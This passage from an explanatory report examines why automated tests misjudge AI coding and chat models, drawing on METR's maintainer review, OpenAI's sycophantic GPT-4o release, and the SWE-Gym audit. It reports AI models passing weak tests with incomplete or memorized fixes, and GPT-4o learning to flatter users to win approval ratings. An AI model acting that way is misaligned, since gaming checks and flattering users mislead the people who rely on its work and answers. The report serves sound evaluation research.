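By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound tasks make up only 70%. They may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed what strict tests required, or reproduced original fixes memorized in training. OpenAI's figures do not show how often each of these happened.

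### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Qi and colleagues had already found that most of the passing patches from early repair systems were wrong. METR examined whether newer AI models had the same problem in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who had written each patch. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and in the main comparison the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests.

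Maintainers accepted between about a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the checks, depending on the model. As a baseline, METR also had them review 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing AI patches.

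METR's averages suggest a slightly lower figure. The share of tasks with an accepted patch was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of tasks had a patch that passed the tests and about 23% had one that was accepted, before the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after the adjustment.

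The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error ranges don't account for this. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers were equally likely to reject a good patch whoever wrote it, and that they never accepted a bad one by mistake. The study gives strong evidence that many passing patches would be rejected, but it can't establish whether the share is 40% or 50%.

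The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes by any standard. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests couldn't detect these flaws, which matter to anyone who has to maintain the code for years but may not matter to a company that wants a quick repair to a program it will discard next month. The manager should therefore ask the experts to record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

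METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of the problems. This result is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4% because OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, while METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. Newer models might also do better.

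### Deciding in advance what an objection can block

If the experts find a problem, the manager has to weigh it against a good score. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 and wrongly decided to release the flattering update to GPT-4o.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and explains how the company trained, tested and released the update. Willison (2025) compared it to a good post-mortem of a system failure.

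The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it compared the model with | Result |
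|---|---|---|
| Prepared evaluations | Tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Their ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | The Model Spec as the testers understood it, and their own judgement | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
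| Test for flattery | The Model Spec, which discourages it | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI validated the update twice, with users and with expert testers, and got conflicting results. It relied on the users' results, although their approval was weak evidence that they wanted the flattery. The user trial was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to help judge it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would be expected to do well in that trial.

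The testers' evidence was vague. None specifically reported flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good scores and decided to release it. No rule required the company to investigate further.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as hoped. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

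OpenAI's failure was in how it evaluated the model, not in its specification. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but the company had no test for it and gave too little weight to the people who noticed something wrong. A specific test might have caught the problem before anyone had to interpret a tester's feeling.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also added tests for flattery and planned an extra trial stage for users who volunteer to give feedback. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

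These changes would probably have delayed the April update, but neither account shows how many good updates they would also delay. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If testers often have doubts about harmless updates, a rule that lets any one of them stop a release would delay many of those updates too.

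The manager could make a less drastic rule. For example, if two reviewers independently describe the same problem, the company postpones the release until somebody has tested for it. An objection about security might stop the release immediately, while one about the style of comments might not. The manager should write these rules down before seeing the score, because a good result makes it tempting to dismiss objections.

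### Correcting the specification

When an expert and a test disagree about a model, training the model further may make it worse if the test was wrong.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such faults in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training, whose hidden tests supply the verifiable reward. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined each condition the tests required a fix to meet. If either model suspected that a condition was unfair, AI agents wrote a different fix that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. This showed whether the tests rejected that fix, though an AI model still judged whether the fix was reasonable.

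Of the 2,001 tasks the researchers judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In a sample of tasks they used for a training experiment, such tests affected 74% of the tasks the model had never solved, compared with 20% of those it had sometimes solved. A developer who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the unsolved tasks were just difficult.

The researchers repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. After they added a single sentence to one task, the model solved it in seven of eight attempts, up from none. On average, the repairs raised successes by 2.1 out of eight. The researchers had not trained the model in between, so the improvement came from the better description. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all their checks, and the researchers removed the tasks they couldn't repair.

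They then trained copies of a model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The copies trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on a newer version of SWE-bench Pro. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so most of the benefit probably came from replacing bad tasks. The gains are modest, and SWE-bench Verified also has flawed tests.

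Zhang and colleagues also found that at least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks were wrong. They added tests that caught about a quarter of these false passes, but this didn't detectably change the trained model's scores. The tests used to score the model might also miss such mistakes, so the result doesn't show that false passes are harmless.

Engineers who build safety-critical systems also allow for mistakes in the requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes separate steps for validating a machine-learning model's safety requirements and for verifying the model. If the model fails a requirement, the team may need to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement.

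In one example, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing. Engineers turn this into a rule that the vision model's box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Suppose the model draws a box that is 12% too large. If the car would still stop safely, the engineers may have set the limit too low, but if it wouldn't, they need a better model.

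A team under pressure could use this as an excuse to relax any requirement its model fails. The manager can reduce the risk by having someone outside the development team approve each change to the specification, and by testing both the old and new versions of the model against the corrected specification.

The model can sometimes help find faults. Hollander, writing on the Foretellix blog, notes that some of OpenAI's recent incidents began with tasks that were accidentally impossible, for example because an external link was broken. He suggests rewarding a model for reporting an impossible task or a checker that it could fool. Developers could then look for similar faults elsewhere. He points out that this would reveal nothing about faults that models don't report.

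### What expert review costs and where it fails

Reviews take a lot of skilled work. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, a total of 5,097 reviews, yet engineers later found at least 82 faulty problems among the 500 that OpenAI had kept. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks. If each of those 1,430 reviews took half an hour, the total would be 715 hours.

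The manager can learn something useful in fewer expert hours by having two experts read the same 100 patches. At the same rate, those 200 reviews would take about 100 hours. That is twice the time needed for one expert to read each patch, but it shows how often the two disagree.

The experts will probably disagree, as METR's maintainers did with decisions their projects had already made. But those maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and the human patches their projects had accepted averaged about 90%, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. If experts can only answer yes or no, a small difference of taste can look like a dispute about whether the code works.

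In the SWE-Gym audit, two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches that the AI models had labelled as false passes. Without knowing the labels, one researcher judged 10 of the patches wrong, and the other judged 12 wrong. Discussion can settle some disagreements, particularly if one expert has missed a fact. If the experts want different things from the software, the manager has to choose between them or ask the people who will use it.

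AI models can do some of the reading. They are most useful when they produce something a person can check, such as an alternative fix that a test wrongly rejects. Their verdicts alone are less reliable. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, though it named the defect in 16 of those reviews, which a manager who read only the verdicts would have missed. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task.

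Longer work is harder to review. The human patches in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average, while those in an earlier METR comparison changed over 500. An expert may be able to check every line of a short patch but can miss a problem in how the parts of a long one fit together.

Long tasks are also hard to test. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the task length Claude Opus 4.6 could handle at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR had little evidence of where the model's abilities ended. Lee adds that people at work may disagree about whether somebody has done a job well.

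METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Experts can therefore still judge some work that has no automatic check. Judging would be harder if a design looked good and its flaws appeared only after months of use.

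If nobody can assess the model's work in time, the manager can ask for smaller pieces or wait to see how the results turn out before relying on them. Neither helps much if a mistake would do serious damage before anyone noticed. The company may then have to keep the model away from certain parts of the product, such as the code that encrypts customers' data, until it finds someone who can review the changes.
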